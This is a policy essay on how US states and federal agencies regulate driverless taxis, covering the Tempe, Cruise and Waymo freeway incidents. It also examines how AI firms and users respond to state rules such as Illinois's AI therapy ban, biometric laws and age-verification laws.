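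In California the state decides whether and how driverless cars operate, so San Diego's council could only urge state leaders to give cities that power. It did so unanimously on 14 September, about two weeks after Waymo opened to the public in San Diego (Voice of San Diego, *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*, 2026). Two council members held an event that day with transport workers and labour leaders (KPBS, *San Diego City Councilmembers want to slow down rollout of autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Driverless taxis had also been in the news for getting in the way of emergency crews (Trevellyan, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*, 2026). Local transport officials renewed the demand for local control in November, after an incident at a trolley station and a state order that took Waymo off California's freeways (Murga, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles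 continues*, 2026).

San Diego has a good case on some matters, because it knows its fire stations and trolley crossings better than the state does, and a blocked ambulance is a local harm. But the council asked for power over whether the cars may operate at all, not just where they may stop. If every city in a metropolitan area had that power, a taxi might be unable to complete a trip across town. California could let cities set conditions at stations, kerbs and emergency scenes, and still decide on deployment itself.

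A company needs permission from both the city and the state to test self-driving cars in New York City. The city gave Waymo its first permit in August 2025, for up to eight cars in Manhattan and downtown Brooklyn with a trained employee at the wheel. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited commercial services in the rest of the state, but she withdrew the plan the next month because it lacked support in the legislature.

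Boston councillors proposed an ordinance in 2025 that would require a human safety operator in every self-driving car and a study of the effect on jobs. The operator requirement would change little now, because Massachusetts already allows only testing with a licensed driver in the car. It would matter if the state legalised driverless services and let cities set their own rules.

### The unions' case and the companies' case

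Unions have had more success in state legislatures than in city halls. Groups tied to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, helped block bills this year that would have expanded the use of driverless vehicles. The bills had stalled in at least eight states by May, including New York, Virginia, Oregon and Maryland, according to Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026). The unions argued that the vehicles would cost jobs, endanger road users and weaken local control.

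The jobs argument is the strongest of the three, because the purpose of a driverless taxi is to remove the driver. Ride-hailing drivers often rent their cars or borrow to buy them, and a city that loses thousands of these jobs in a few years will not replace them quickly. But a rule that requires a monitor preserves the driver's wage at riders' expense and removes most of the service's advantage over an ordinary taxi. A fee on driverless rides to fund retraining would spread the cost more widely and leave the service running.

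Companies respond mainly with crash figures. Waymo reports that over 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than human drivers would have been, 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo made the comparison itself, and Electrek notes that its cars mainly drive in lower-speed areas, but a favourable choice of roads would not easily explain a gap this large. The gap therefore weakens the claim that Waymo's cars endanger road users. The figures don't address complaints about blocked fire engines, which may cause harm without any crash, and they don't cover Tesla or Zoox.

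Companies also point to the benefits for people who cannot drive. An officer of the National Federation of the Blind of Texas welcomed Waymo's opening in Houston because blind riders could count on its cars to accept their guide dogs. Such riders gain more than most, but councils can easily overlook them when voting because they are scattered, while taxi drivers are organised.

The eight stalled bills strongly affect where driverless cars go next. New York City, Portland and Baltimore are all on Waymo's map, but New York, Oregon and Maryland have no permit for a driverless service. A company that has mapped the streets and can meet any insurance requirement still cannot open there. Union influence has probably kept driverless taxis away from more Americans than strict permits like California's have.

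## Do safety lessons from driverless cars cross state lines?

Safety lessons cross state lines within weeks when one company runs the same software in every city, and much more slowly when one government has to learn from another. If a car mishandles construction zones in California, the company's cars in Arizona have the same fault, and one update can fix them all. Arizona's officials may hear about the fault only from the news. Three cases show how much this difference matters: a death in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018; an injury in San Francisco in 2023 that led to the robotaxi company Cruise losing its driverless permits; and Waymo's trouble on freeways in 2026.

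### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was driving itself, with one employee at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes but cannot make rules, published its findings in 2019.

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent, then waited one second before acting, because Uber had added a delay to prevent needless hard braking. Uber had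 also turned off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

The employee, whose job was to catch such mistakes, had been looking at a phone. The NTSB named that distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak safety culture and Arizona's "insufficient oversight" of testing among the contributing factors. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one.

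Arizona did not require Uber to tell the state how its tests were going. Days after the death, The New York Times reported from internal documents that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to average 13 miles between interventions by their operators. Waymo had reported about 5,600 miles for its tests in California, where companies had to publish the figure. Companies count interventions differently, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but a gap that wide would have given Arizona's officials a reason to ask questions.

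Uber stopped its tests in every city immediately after the crash, and Governor Ducey, who had welcomed the company fifteen months before, suspended its testing eight days later. When Uber let its California permit lapse that month, the state told the company that any new application would have to address the Arizona investigation. Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December with Pennsylvania's approval, using two employees in each car and a speed limit of 25 miles an hour.

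Arizona itself changed less. The NTSB recommended that the state require companies to apply before testing, with a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and that it have experts review the applications. When legislators wrote the state's driverless-car rules into statute in 2021, they still let companies certify their own cars. The NTSB also asked NHTSA to require safety self-assessments from every company that tests on public roads, but NHTSA kept them voluntary.

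### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her and stopped. The taxi's software then misclassified the crash as a side impact. Cruise had programmed the taxi to pull over after a minor collision, so it moved towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. When they met officials from the California DMV that day, they played a video of the crash but did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV said the video it saw ended at the first stop. Lawyers hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had meant the video to show the dragging without their describing it, and that a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing the rest. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government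 agency and obtained the full video about ten days after the meeting. Cruise's first crash report to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, partly because the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars in every city. It had kept running them for more than three weeks after learning what happened in the crash, including in Texas and Arizona, where no state agency had ordered it to stop. In November it recalled the software on 950 cars so that they would stay stopped after a similar crash. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine over its reports about the crash, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

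Unlike self-certification, California's permit gave officials a reason to meet Cruise and ask for the video, and it let them suspend the permit when the company's answer was incomplete. At the time, Texas had no permit to suspend, and its cities had no power to regulate the cars. A 2025 law now lets the Texas DMV suspend a dangerous operator, though the arrival of more driverless services in Austin probably did as much to prompt it as Cruise did.

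### Waymo on the freeways, 2026

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in California in November 2025. Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists six cases in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. Then on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Some had failed to recognise the zone, and others may have recognised it but prioritised avoiding a different hazard.

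Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to recall the software on 3,871 cars. The new version makes a car slow down when it may be in a construction zone and ranks these zones above other freeway hazards. According to the filing, freeway operations began to resume on 25 June, and every car capable of driverless operation had the new software by 29 June. Freeway rides returned gradually from late July, according to *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026). *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported their return on 29 July.

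On 5 November, after the corrections that followed the May incidents, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that another tried the next day to get past Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November the DMV modified Waymo's deployment permit to keep its driverless cars off California's freeways, where testing without a driver is also forbidden. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that a DMV spokesperson called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering work zones after the corrections.

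Waymo suspended freeway rides the same day in all five areas that had them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It still tests on freeways with trained employees at the wheel (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). California's order covers only that state, so Waymo chose to pause rides elsewhere. The company said it wanted to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

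The timing suggests that the order strongly influenced that choice. In May, Waymo restricted freeway driving one day after the incidents. In November, it waited six days after the Burlingame incident and stopped on the day California acted. But fewer cars were involved in November, and the Highway Patrol video was spreading online that week, so Waymo may have been close to stopping anyway.

To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has set no timetable. On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls with NHTSA, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One covers cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving, and Waymo is still working on the remedy. The other covers intersections where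 a person is directing traffic. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the update for that recall on 6 November.

| | Tempe, 2018 | San Francisco, 2023 | Freeways, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What failed | Software lost track of a pedestrian; operator was distracted | Software moved the car after a crash | Software missed construction zones or ranked them too low |
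| Who found out | Police and the NTSB | Cruise, which held back the facts; then NHTSA and California | Waymo and California |
| Who acted first | Uber, then Arizona | California | Waymo in the spring; California in November |
| What changed elsewhere | California and Pennsylvania set terms for Uber's return | Cruise stopped driverless cars in every city | Waymo stopped freeway rides in every city |

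### One update for every city

Waymo owns its cars, so it can correct all of them without asking anyone to visit a garage. Many owners of ordinary cars ignore recall notices for years, while Waymo took two weeks in June to update every affected vehicle. People in Miami got software shaped by mistakes in Phoenix and San Francisco without Florida's or any other government having to act. Restrictions can spread across states in the same way. In a recall over flooded roads, Waymo tightened its cars' weather limits and changed their maps, and every affected car had the changes by 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA.

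A fix based on a wrong diagnosis reaches every city as quickly as a good one. Waymo's first response to the Phoenix cases did not prevent the Bay Area cases a month later, and its June recall did not prevent the three cases in November.

School buses are another example. American drivers must stop while a school bus has its red lights flashing. In autumn 2025 the Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras, counted 19 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed a stopped bus. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children travelled to and from school. Waymo declined, and the district could not force it to. In December Waymo recalled its software because cars that stopped for a bus sometimes set off again too early. By then all the affected cars had the corrected version, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). But cars kept passing stopped buses,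 and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering nearly 3,000 vehicles, into whether the update had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

A software update also helps only the company that makes it. When Waymo corrects its software, engineers at Zoox and Tesla can read the recall filing, but they will learn little from it beyond the kind of mistake. The filing on construction zones gives the cause in a sentence. The NTSB's report on the Tempe crash describes the software's decisions moment by moment, so any competitor could check whether its own cars would lose track of a pedestrian in the same way. But full investigations are rare and take a year or more. Regulators could spread lessons faster by collecting the sensor recordings from serious incidents and requiring every company to test its software on them.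 Companies would resist giving recordings to competitors, but a regulator could run the tests itself and publish only the results.

### What regulators get to see

Most of what governments know about driverless cars comes from companies, so it depends on what companies must report.

| Source of the duty | What a company must report | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Federal crash-reporting order | Crashes, including serious ones within five days | Dangerous driving that causes no crash; miles driven |
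| Federal recall law | Safety defects, with cause and remedy | Faults the company does not judge to be defects |
| California | Collisions and takeovers in testing; data on passenger services | Much of the detail covers testing only |
| Arizona | Certification before driverless operation | How the cars perform afterwards |
| Texas | Certification and an emergency plan, for state authorisation | Much the same |

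NHTSA's 2021 crash-reporting order applies in every state, so the same reporting rules cover a crash in Houston and one in San Francisco. NHTSA amended the order in April 2025, effective 16 June. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They no longer have to report a crash of a car with driver-assistance software, such as Tesla's Autopilot, merely because the car needed towing. They must still report it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the car hit a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*. The consumer group argued that NHTSA should have strengthened the programme instead.

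The towing change matters less for driverless taxis than for ordinary cars with driver assistance. A bigger gap for taxis is that the order covers only crashes. None of the incidents on Route 101 in November involved a collision, and passing a school bus doesn't involve one unless the car hits a child. The federal government learned about the Phoenix construction zones because Waymo decided that its cars had a defect, which triggers a duty to file a recall. A company that judged the same behaviour acceptable could have chosen not to report it.

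Companies can also ask NHTSA to treat parts of a crash report as confidential. Tesla did so for the descriptions of its early robotaxi crashes in Austin, so Texans could learn from the public data that a Tesla taxi had crashed but not how.

California collects more, because companies testing there also give the state collision reports and yearly takeover counts. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) reports more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. But most of Waymo's driving in the state is no longer testing. A California State Assembly paper puts the company's deployed mileage since 2023 at 61.5 million, and the takeover figures include none of it. The Public Utilities Commission collects quarterly data from passenger services, including miles driven.

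California tightened its rules for driverless cars in April 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Separately, since July 2026, California police can give a company a formal notice when one of its driverless cars breaks traffic law, and the company must pass the notice to the DMV. The notice can cover a car that ignores an officer or passes a stopped bus, even if it hits nothing. Other states could copy this cheaply, since it uses police who are already on the road.

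Arizona and Texas publish nothing comparable to California's yearly figures. Austin's city government has tried to fill some of the gap by keeping a public list of complaints and incidents since 2023. The list shows where people are annoyed, but an increase in complaints may only mean that there are more driverless cars.

### How safe are the cars?

In Waymo's own comparison, the newest and by far the largest, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 270 million miles. Waymo's researchers calculate the human benchmark by dividing the number of police-recorded crashes in the areas where its cars operate by the miles people drive there. They then adjust for the streets Waymo uses and for crashes that people don't report to the police.

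That last adjustment makes human drivers look worse, so critics have reason to examine it. Federal researchers have estimated that people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes. For every 68 crashes the police know of, the benchmark counts 100, and an 82% reduction leaves Waymo with 18. Without the adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%, so most of the gap would remain.

The 95% reduction in serious injuries and deaths is based on few crashes. In Waymo's 2025 benchmark, human drivers had roughly one such crash every 4.5 million miles. At that rate, they would have about 60 in 270 million miles, and a 95% reduction would leave about three. One or two more would noticeably change the percentage, but the cars would still do far better than average.

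Waymo employees wrote most of the published studies. Their 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covered 56.7 million miles and found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than the benchmark. An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re is a useful check because it counted liability claims instead of police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than human drivers in the same areas. Swiss Re supplied the human data, but it worked with Waymo on the study. Outsiders can check Waymo's crashes against the federal reports. The miles are harder to check outside California because the federal order does not require companies to report them.

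The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and teenage drivers in old cars. A city deciding whether to allow the taxis should probably use that benchmark, because those are the drivers on its roads. A rider choosing between a Waymo and a sober professional in a new car would want a comparison with that kind of driver, and the gap would be smaller.

Crash rates are also a poor guide to rare failures. In April 2023 Cruise announced that its cars had been in 54% fewer collisions over their first million driverless miles than human drivers in a comparable driving environment. Six months later one of its cars dragged a woman along a street, and the company hid it. Regulators could not tell from a good average how the software would behave after an unusual crash, or how the company would respond. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Nusca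 that companies would earn more trust by being open about their limitations, such as their use of remote staff to help stuck cars.

No published study appears to compare the safety of driverless cars in strict and lenient states. Waymo's figures could not settle the question, because the company runs the same software everywhere. If its cars crash less often in Phoenix than in San Francisco, the most likely reason is Phoenix's wider, emptier streets. Strict rules might matter most for companies with weaker software, but those companies have driven far fewer miles and tend to start in lenient states. A fair test would need several of them to operate in both strict and lenient states, and every state to record miles and incidents the same way.

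### Who benefits from California's enforcement?

Free-riding means benefiting from something someone else pays for. When California suspended Cruise in 2023, Cruise's driverless cars were off Houston's streets within days, at no cost to Texas. In 2026 Phoenix and Miami were similarly protected from Waymo's freeway faults. California's DMV paid the staff who read the reports and interviewed the company, and the agency took the legal risk of restricting the company.

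This is good for Arizona but can lead California to do too little. Suppose that each year a larger inspection team would cost California $3 million and prevent $2 million of harm to Californians and another $2 million to people in other states. The country would gain $1 million a year from hiring the team. But if California's legislature counted only the benefit to its own residents, it would see a loss of $1 million a year and refuse.

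Lenient states also take risks that benefit California. Phoenix had Waymo's driverless taxis years before San Francisco, so Arizonans were exposed to earlier versions of the software. Texas school buses revealed a fault that California's reporting rules had not. The construction-zone failures began in Phoenix, where Waymo could study them before the Bay Area cases. Strict and lenient states have learned from each other, mostly by accident.

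California's oversight protects other states only from companies that also want to drive in California. Tesla's taxis and Aurora's trucks first ran without drivers in Texas, so California's DMV had no driverless permit to suspend. If one of these companies hid a crash as Cruise did, Texas would have to find out for itself or rely on NHTSA. Texas therefore most needs its own oversight of companies that stay out of California. More truck companies may come under California's oversight, since its April rules opened the state to heavy driverless vehicles.

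Even for Waymo, the protection outside California is voluntary. California's order doesn't stop the company from returning to freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin at any time. It will probably resume there first, because it can do so as soon as it trusts its own remedy, while in California it must also persuade the DMV. If that happens, drivers and road workers in the other three states will be the first at risk if the remedy fails.

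### If Washington overrules California

Congress could end California's role in regulating how automated vehicles perform by passing a bill like the SELF DRIVE Act, which would bar states from doing so. A state could still keep cars off a given road for ordinary traffic reasons. But the DMV's order bars a single company, Waymo, from freeways until it shows that its software can recognise construction zones. Waymo could argue that this is a performance test, and a court might well agree. California used a condition on Waymo's deployment permit to remove freeways from its service without shutting the rest down. If a court sided with Waymo, the state's power to set such conditions would shrink to matters such as insurance.

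NHTSA would remain, but it works more slowly. It can investigate, press for a recall and go to court over an imminent hazard, but it issues no operating permit that it could quickly restrict. California acted six days after the cars entered the closure near Burlingame. NHTSA opened its inquiry into the school-bus remedy about eleven months after the recall, although cars had kept passing buses.

Losing California's oversight would matter most with a company like Cruise, which kept carrying passengers for three weeks after it knew about the dragging and stopped only when the state intervened, and least with one that stops its own cars promptly, as Waymo did in May. Legislators cannot know in advance how the next operator will behave.

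Supporters of a single federal rule are right that a driverless car's software is the same in every state and that one competent regulator could supervise it at lower cost than fifty could. Federal supervision could also cover companies that avoid California. For that to work, Congress would have to let NHTSA suspend part of a service within days and require companies to report near misses and traffic violations as well as crashes. If a bill removed the state's power without creating a federal equivalent, road workers in both California and Arizona would have to rely on the company's own judgement.

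## Do firms and users sort by the rules on software agents?

Firms sort by state rules on software agents, mostly by switching off a product or feature in a state and hardly ever by moving. Users sort by picking another app or disguising their location. A software agent can reach all fifty states on the day it launches, so its maker mostly decides which states to leave out, whereas a driverless-taxi company has to choose which cities to enter because it needs streets and a depot.

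### Illinois and the therapy apps

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's ban on AI therapy, the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, on 1 August 2025, and it took effect at once. Nobody may provide, advertise or offer therapy "to the public in this State", including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for billing, scheduling and notes, but not to hold therapeutic conversations with clients, detect their emotions or write treatment plans that no professional reviews. The state's professional regulator, IDFPR, can impose a fine of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm. Its announcement, *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), presented the law as protection for patients and therapists' jobs.

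Ash, an app marketed as the first AI designed for therapy, stopped letting people in Illinois set up profiles. A pop-up message told them that the state was still working out its policy and that "we've decided not to operate in Illinois" (Axios, *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist*, 2025). *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* (Shastri, 2025) reports that by October the app was urging Illinois users to email their legislators. It complained that the law had banned apps like Ash but not the unregulated chatbots that worried legislators. The complaint has some merit, because many people use ChatGPT as a therapist, but OpenAI does not sell it as one and many of the state laws don't cover it.

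Earkick stayed in Illinois. Its chief executive, Karin Andrea Stephan, told Shastri that much about the law was still "very muddy". In September 2025, the company changed its website's description of its chatbot from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". The act exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, so the new wording may have made Earkick legal. It may not have, because a chatbot that answers a distressed person does much more than a self-help leaflet. Either way, the company could change the label without changing what the chatbot told users.

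Illinois therefore lost an app that openly offered therapy and kept one that stopped using the word. This is an awkward result for a safety law, because a developer that tests its product as a treatment will want to describe it as one. A Dartmouth College team ran the first known randomised trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot, with a person monitoring every conversation. After eight weeks, users had meaningfully milder symptoms than people who did not use it. Nicholas Jacobson, whose lab led the trial, told Shastri that Illinois had no clear way for a developer to submit such evidence and get permission.

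How much the label protects a company depends on enforcement, and Illinois has so far given little sign of how it will enforce the act. The head of the regulator told CNN, in a story that KVIA carried, that the agency would review complaints case by case. The agency does not appear to have announced any fines under the act.

A small app can afford to leave the states that ban it. By Ruder's count, seven states ban AI therapy chatbots. They have about 32 million people between them, so a company could block users in all seven and keep nine-tenths of the American market. Utah allows therapy chatbots that disclose what they are, and it protects companies from claims that they practised therapy without a licence if they file a thorough safety policy (Lopopolo 2026, *U.S. states are all over the map on how to regulate AI*), but moving there would not free Ash from Illinois's ban.

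### Features that stop at the state line

Large companies withhold single features more often than whole products, and have done so for years in Illinois. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face, fingerprint or voice. People can sue for $1,000 for each careless violation and $5,000 for each reckless or deliberate one. Texas has a similar law, but only its attorney general can enforce it.

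| Company | What it withheld | Where | Its stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | A tool that matched selfies to paintings | Illinois and Texas | None |
| Meta, 2022 | Face filters and avatars | Illinois and Texas | To avoid "meritless and distracting litigation" |
| Ring, 2025 | Doorbell cameras that recognise familiar faces | Illinois, Texas and Portland, Oregon | None |
| Google, more recently | Ask Photos, an AI search tool for a user's own pictures | Illinois and Texas | None |

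Only Meta explained its decision. It said that its filters were not facial recognition and that neither state's law covered them, and it planned to bring them back with an opt-in screen, according to Axios' *Meta to disable AR filters in Texas, Illinois* (2022). Amazon's camera company, Ring (2025), answered a written question about Illinois, Texas and Portland by saying only that customers should obey the law where they live. The digital-rights group EFF sees Ring's choice not to offer the feature there as a strong sign that it would not survive legal scrutiny. Engadget guesses in *Google's Ask Photos feature isn't available in Texas and Illinois* that two privacy settlements led to Google's decision. These inferences are reasonable, and nobody has suggested a better explanation for why companies keep excluding the same two states.

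The possible damages help explain the caution. If a million people in Illinois used a face filter without giving proper consent, the company could owe $1 billion at the lower rate. A free filter earns far less than that, so a company that is 95% sure of its legal position may still switch it off. Therapy apps face a smaller threat because the AI therapy act has no clause letting patients sue, but the ban covers their whole product.

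Washington State also had a biometric law by 2018, but people there could still use Google's Art Selfie tool, as Proskauer's *Google App Disables Art Selfie Biometric Comparison Tool in Illinois and Texas* (2018) points out. One explanation is that Washington's definition of biometric data excludes data generated from photographs. This explains the difference better than Washington's reliance on its attorney general for enforcement, because Texas has the same arrangement and Google did not offer the tool there. The case suggests that companies pay close attention to how these statutes are worded, and that a legislature can help keep a product available by changing one definition.

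None of these features is much of an agent, but they show that a company can withhold part of a national product from one state for years without leaving that state. Illinois residents still buy Ring cameras and use Google Photos.

### Threats to leave California

Developers' threats to leave have mostly been about California, and most of the companies have stayed. In the summer of 2024, during the debate over SB 1047, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed talk of moving headquarters as a negotiating tactic. Anthropic had itself objected to the bill and won some amendments, so he was not simply defending it.

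Because Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, nobody can know whether it would have driven engineers away, as OpenAI had warned. OpenAI kept growing in San Francisco and took another large office building there later in 2024. In the best-known departure that summer, Elon Musk said he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X to Texas, and blamed a California law on what schools may tell parents about a child's gender identity. He supported SB 1047 a few weeks later.

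SB 53 is the better test because it became law. The large developers said little about leaving California during the debate over it. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead of compliance with its own. The Wall Street Journal did report in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving, but over opposition to the company's plan to restructure as a conventional business. OpenAI denied any plan to leave, and it promised California that it would stay when it settled the restructuring with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that October.

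Where a company is incorporated is even weaker evidence of sorting, because its legal home does not affect whether SB 53 applies. OpenAI's and Anthropic's main companies are registered in Delaware, and Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in 2023, before any state had a frontier law. OpenAI and Anthropic also have offices in New York, which now has its own frontier law.

Nothing so far suggests that a frontier developer left California because of a safety rule. But a year or two is a short time to judge relocation, and a company can expand elsewhere without announcing it. Hiring figures by state would be better evidence than headquarters locations.

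Computing is easier to move than the company. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, warn that a tax on data centers' electricity or water could lead AI companies to "shop" for the places with the lowest taxes, including abroad. Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use. A company can avoid such a tax by building its next data center in another state, but that would not exempt it from SB 53.

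### What star scientists do when taxes change

The best evidence that American states can lose scarce technical people through their own policies comes from research on taxes. In *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners*, Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson (2017) followed star scientists, defined as the top 5% of American inventors by number of patents over the previous ten years. They used the home addresses recorded in patents to trace moves between states from the 1970s to 2010, and compared those moves with changes in state taxes.

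They found that scientists responded strongly. When the share of income that people keep after tax in one state rises by 1% relative to another, the number of stars who move from the second to the first rises by about 1.8% in the long run. The figure for corporate tax is about 1.9%. The moves came after the tax changes, not before, which makes it less likely that something else drove both. Corporate taxes affected scientists who worked for companies but not those in universities or government, as one would expect if taxes were the cause.

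If 1,000 stars a year would have moved to a state and a tax rise cuts their after-tax income there by 5%, about 90 of them would no longer come. This matters for California because AI developers depend on a small number of highly paid people.

A safety rule may not have a similar effect. An income tax takes money directly from the scientist, and moving is the surest way to avoid it. SB 53 takes nothing directly from an engineer's pay, and a company that moves is still subject to it. If the law cost a developer $5 million a year, and the company recovered all of it from the pay of 5,000 employees who each take home $250,000, each would lose $1,000, or 0.4%. On Moretti and Wilson's estimate, that would deter about 7 arrivals in every 1,000. The real effect is probably smaller, because shareholders and customers would bear part of the cost.

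The estimate could also understate the effect of a harsher rule. It concerns small changes in after-tax income, while a ban on some kind of research would prevent a scientist from doing that work in the state. Tennessee's felony for training certain models is the closest example. It gives engineers who build companion chatbots a strong reason to avoid working there, whatever the tax rate.

### Users who stay at home

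Users can avoid a state's rules without moving. The best evidence of what they do comes from age checks on pornography sites. Since January 2023, about half the states have begun requiring adult websites to check that visitors are at least 18, using an identity document or something similar. Pornhub, the largest of these sites, checked ages in Louisiana but blocked all visitors in nearly every other state with such a law. XVideos, its main rival, is based in the Czech Republic and ignored the laws.

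Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, measured the response with Google search data for each state. They used states without such laws to predict how searches would have gone in the states that passed them, then compared the prediction with what happened. They published the design before running the main analysis, and the results held up across 3,200 alternative estimates. Over the three months after a law took effect:

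- searches for Pornhub were 51% lower than predicted;
- searches for XVideos were 48.1% higher;
- searches for VPNs were 23.6% higher. A VPN, or virtual private network, routes a person's traffic through a computer elsewhere, so that a website sees the wrong location.

The published version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), reports the same three figures. Each is relative to its own starting point, so the gain for XVideos does not cancel the loss for Pornhub. The search data also do not distinguish teenagers from adults, and they may place someone using a VPN in the wrong state.

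Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, got round the second problem with a panel of about 550,000 internet users who had agreed to let a measurement company record their browsing. The company knew which part of the country each device belonged to, whatever location its traffic gave. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 largest adult sites before the restrictions:

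| What happened to the time | Hours |
|---|---|
| Already spent on sites that ignored the laws | 50 |
| Continued on restricted sites, apparently by VPN | 30 |
| Moved from restricted sites to sites that ignored the laws | 10 |
| No longer spent on adult sites | 10 |

Only a fifth of the time people had spent on restricted sites disappeared. The VPN figure is inferred because the panel did not record VPN use directly. People in states where Pornhub was closed still spent 46% as much time on it as before, most plausibly through a VPN. The panel included only adults, missed private browsing, and had far more desktop computers than phones. Adults aged 18 to 24 were less likely to stop than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, which is discouraging for laws meant to keep out teenagers.

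### How far this carries over to AI agents

People who lose a therapy chatbot will probably use VPNs less, and switch products more, than these figures suggest. They already have a legal substitute on their phone, a general chatbot that the state law may not cover. People blocked by Pornhub also had legal options, but those required showing identification or using a site that was breaking the law.

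VPNs also work less well for agents that act on a user's behalf than for adult sites, which are mostly free and ask for no account. An agent that books appointments or pays bills may need a card, a phone number and an address, so its maker can tell from a billing address that a customer is probably in Illinois. Companies do not have to check, though, and a free chatbot that asks only for an email address is about as easy to reach through a VPN as Pornhub.

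Direct evidence exists for one AI product, ChatGPT. Italy's privacy regulator restricted it at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Searches for tools that get around blocks rose significantly, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Programmers know more about such tools than most people, and ChatGPT had few rivals that spring, so this is probably close to the most evasion an AI ban would cause. No published study appears to have measured what Ash's users in Illinois did next.

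No study appears to show households moving to another state because of its rules on AI. A later study might, but the first of these laws are barely a year old, and few people change states in any year. People who want protection from an agent have more reason to move than people who want to use one, because a VPN can't protect them, but the agent usually operates in the new state too.

### A banned chatbot, and who pays when it goes wrong

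Suppose a woman in Chicago wants to keep using a therapy chatbot whose maker has blocked Illinois. She sets a VPN to Salt Lake City and opens an account. The chatbot tells her she can stop her antidepressants at once, and she ends up in hospital with a $30,000 bill. The harm falls first on her and her insurer, or on Illinois taxpayers if she is on Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes), while Utah, whose rules the company followed, bears none of it.

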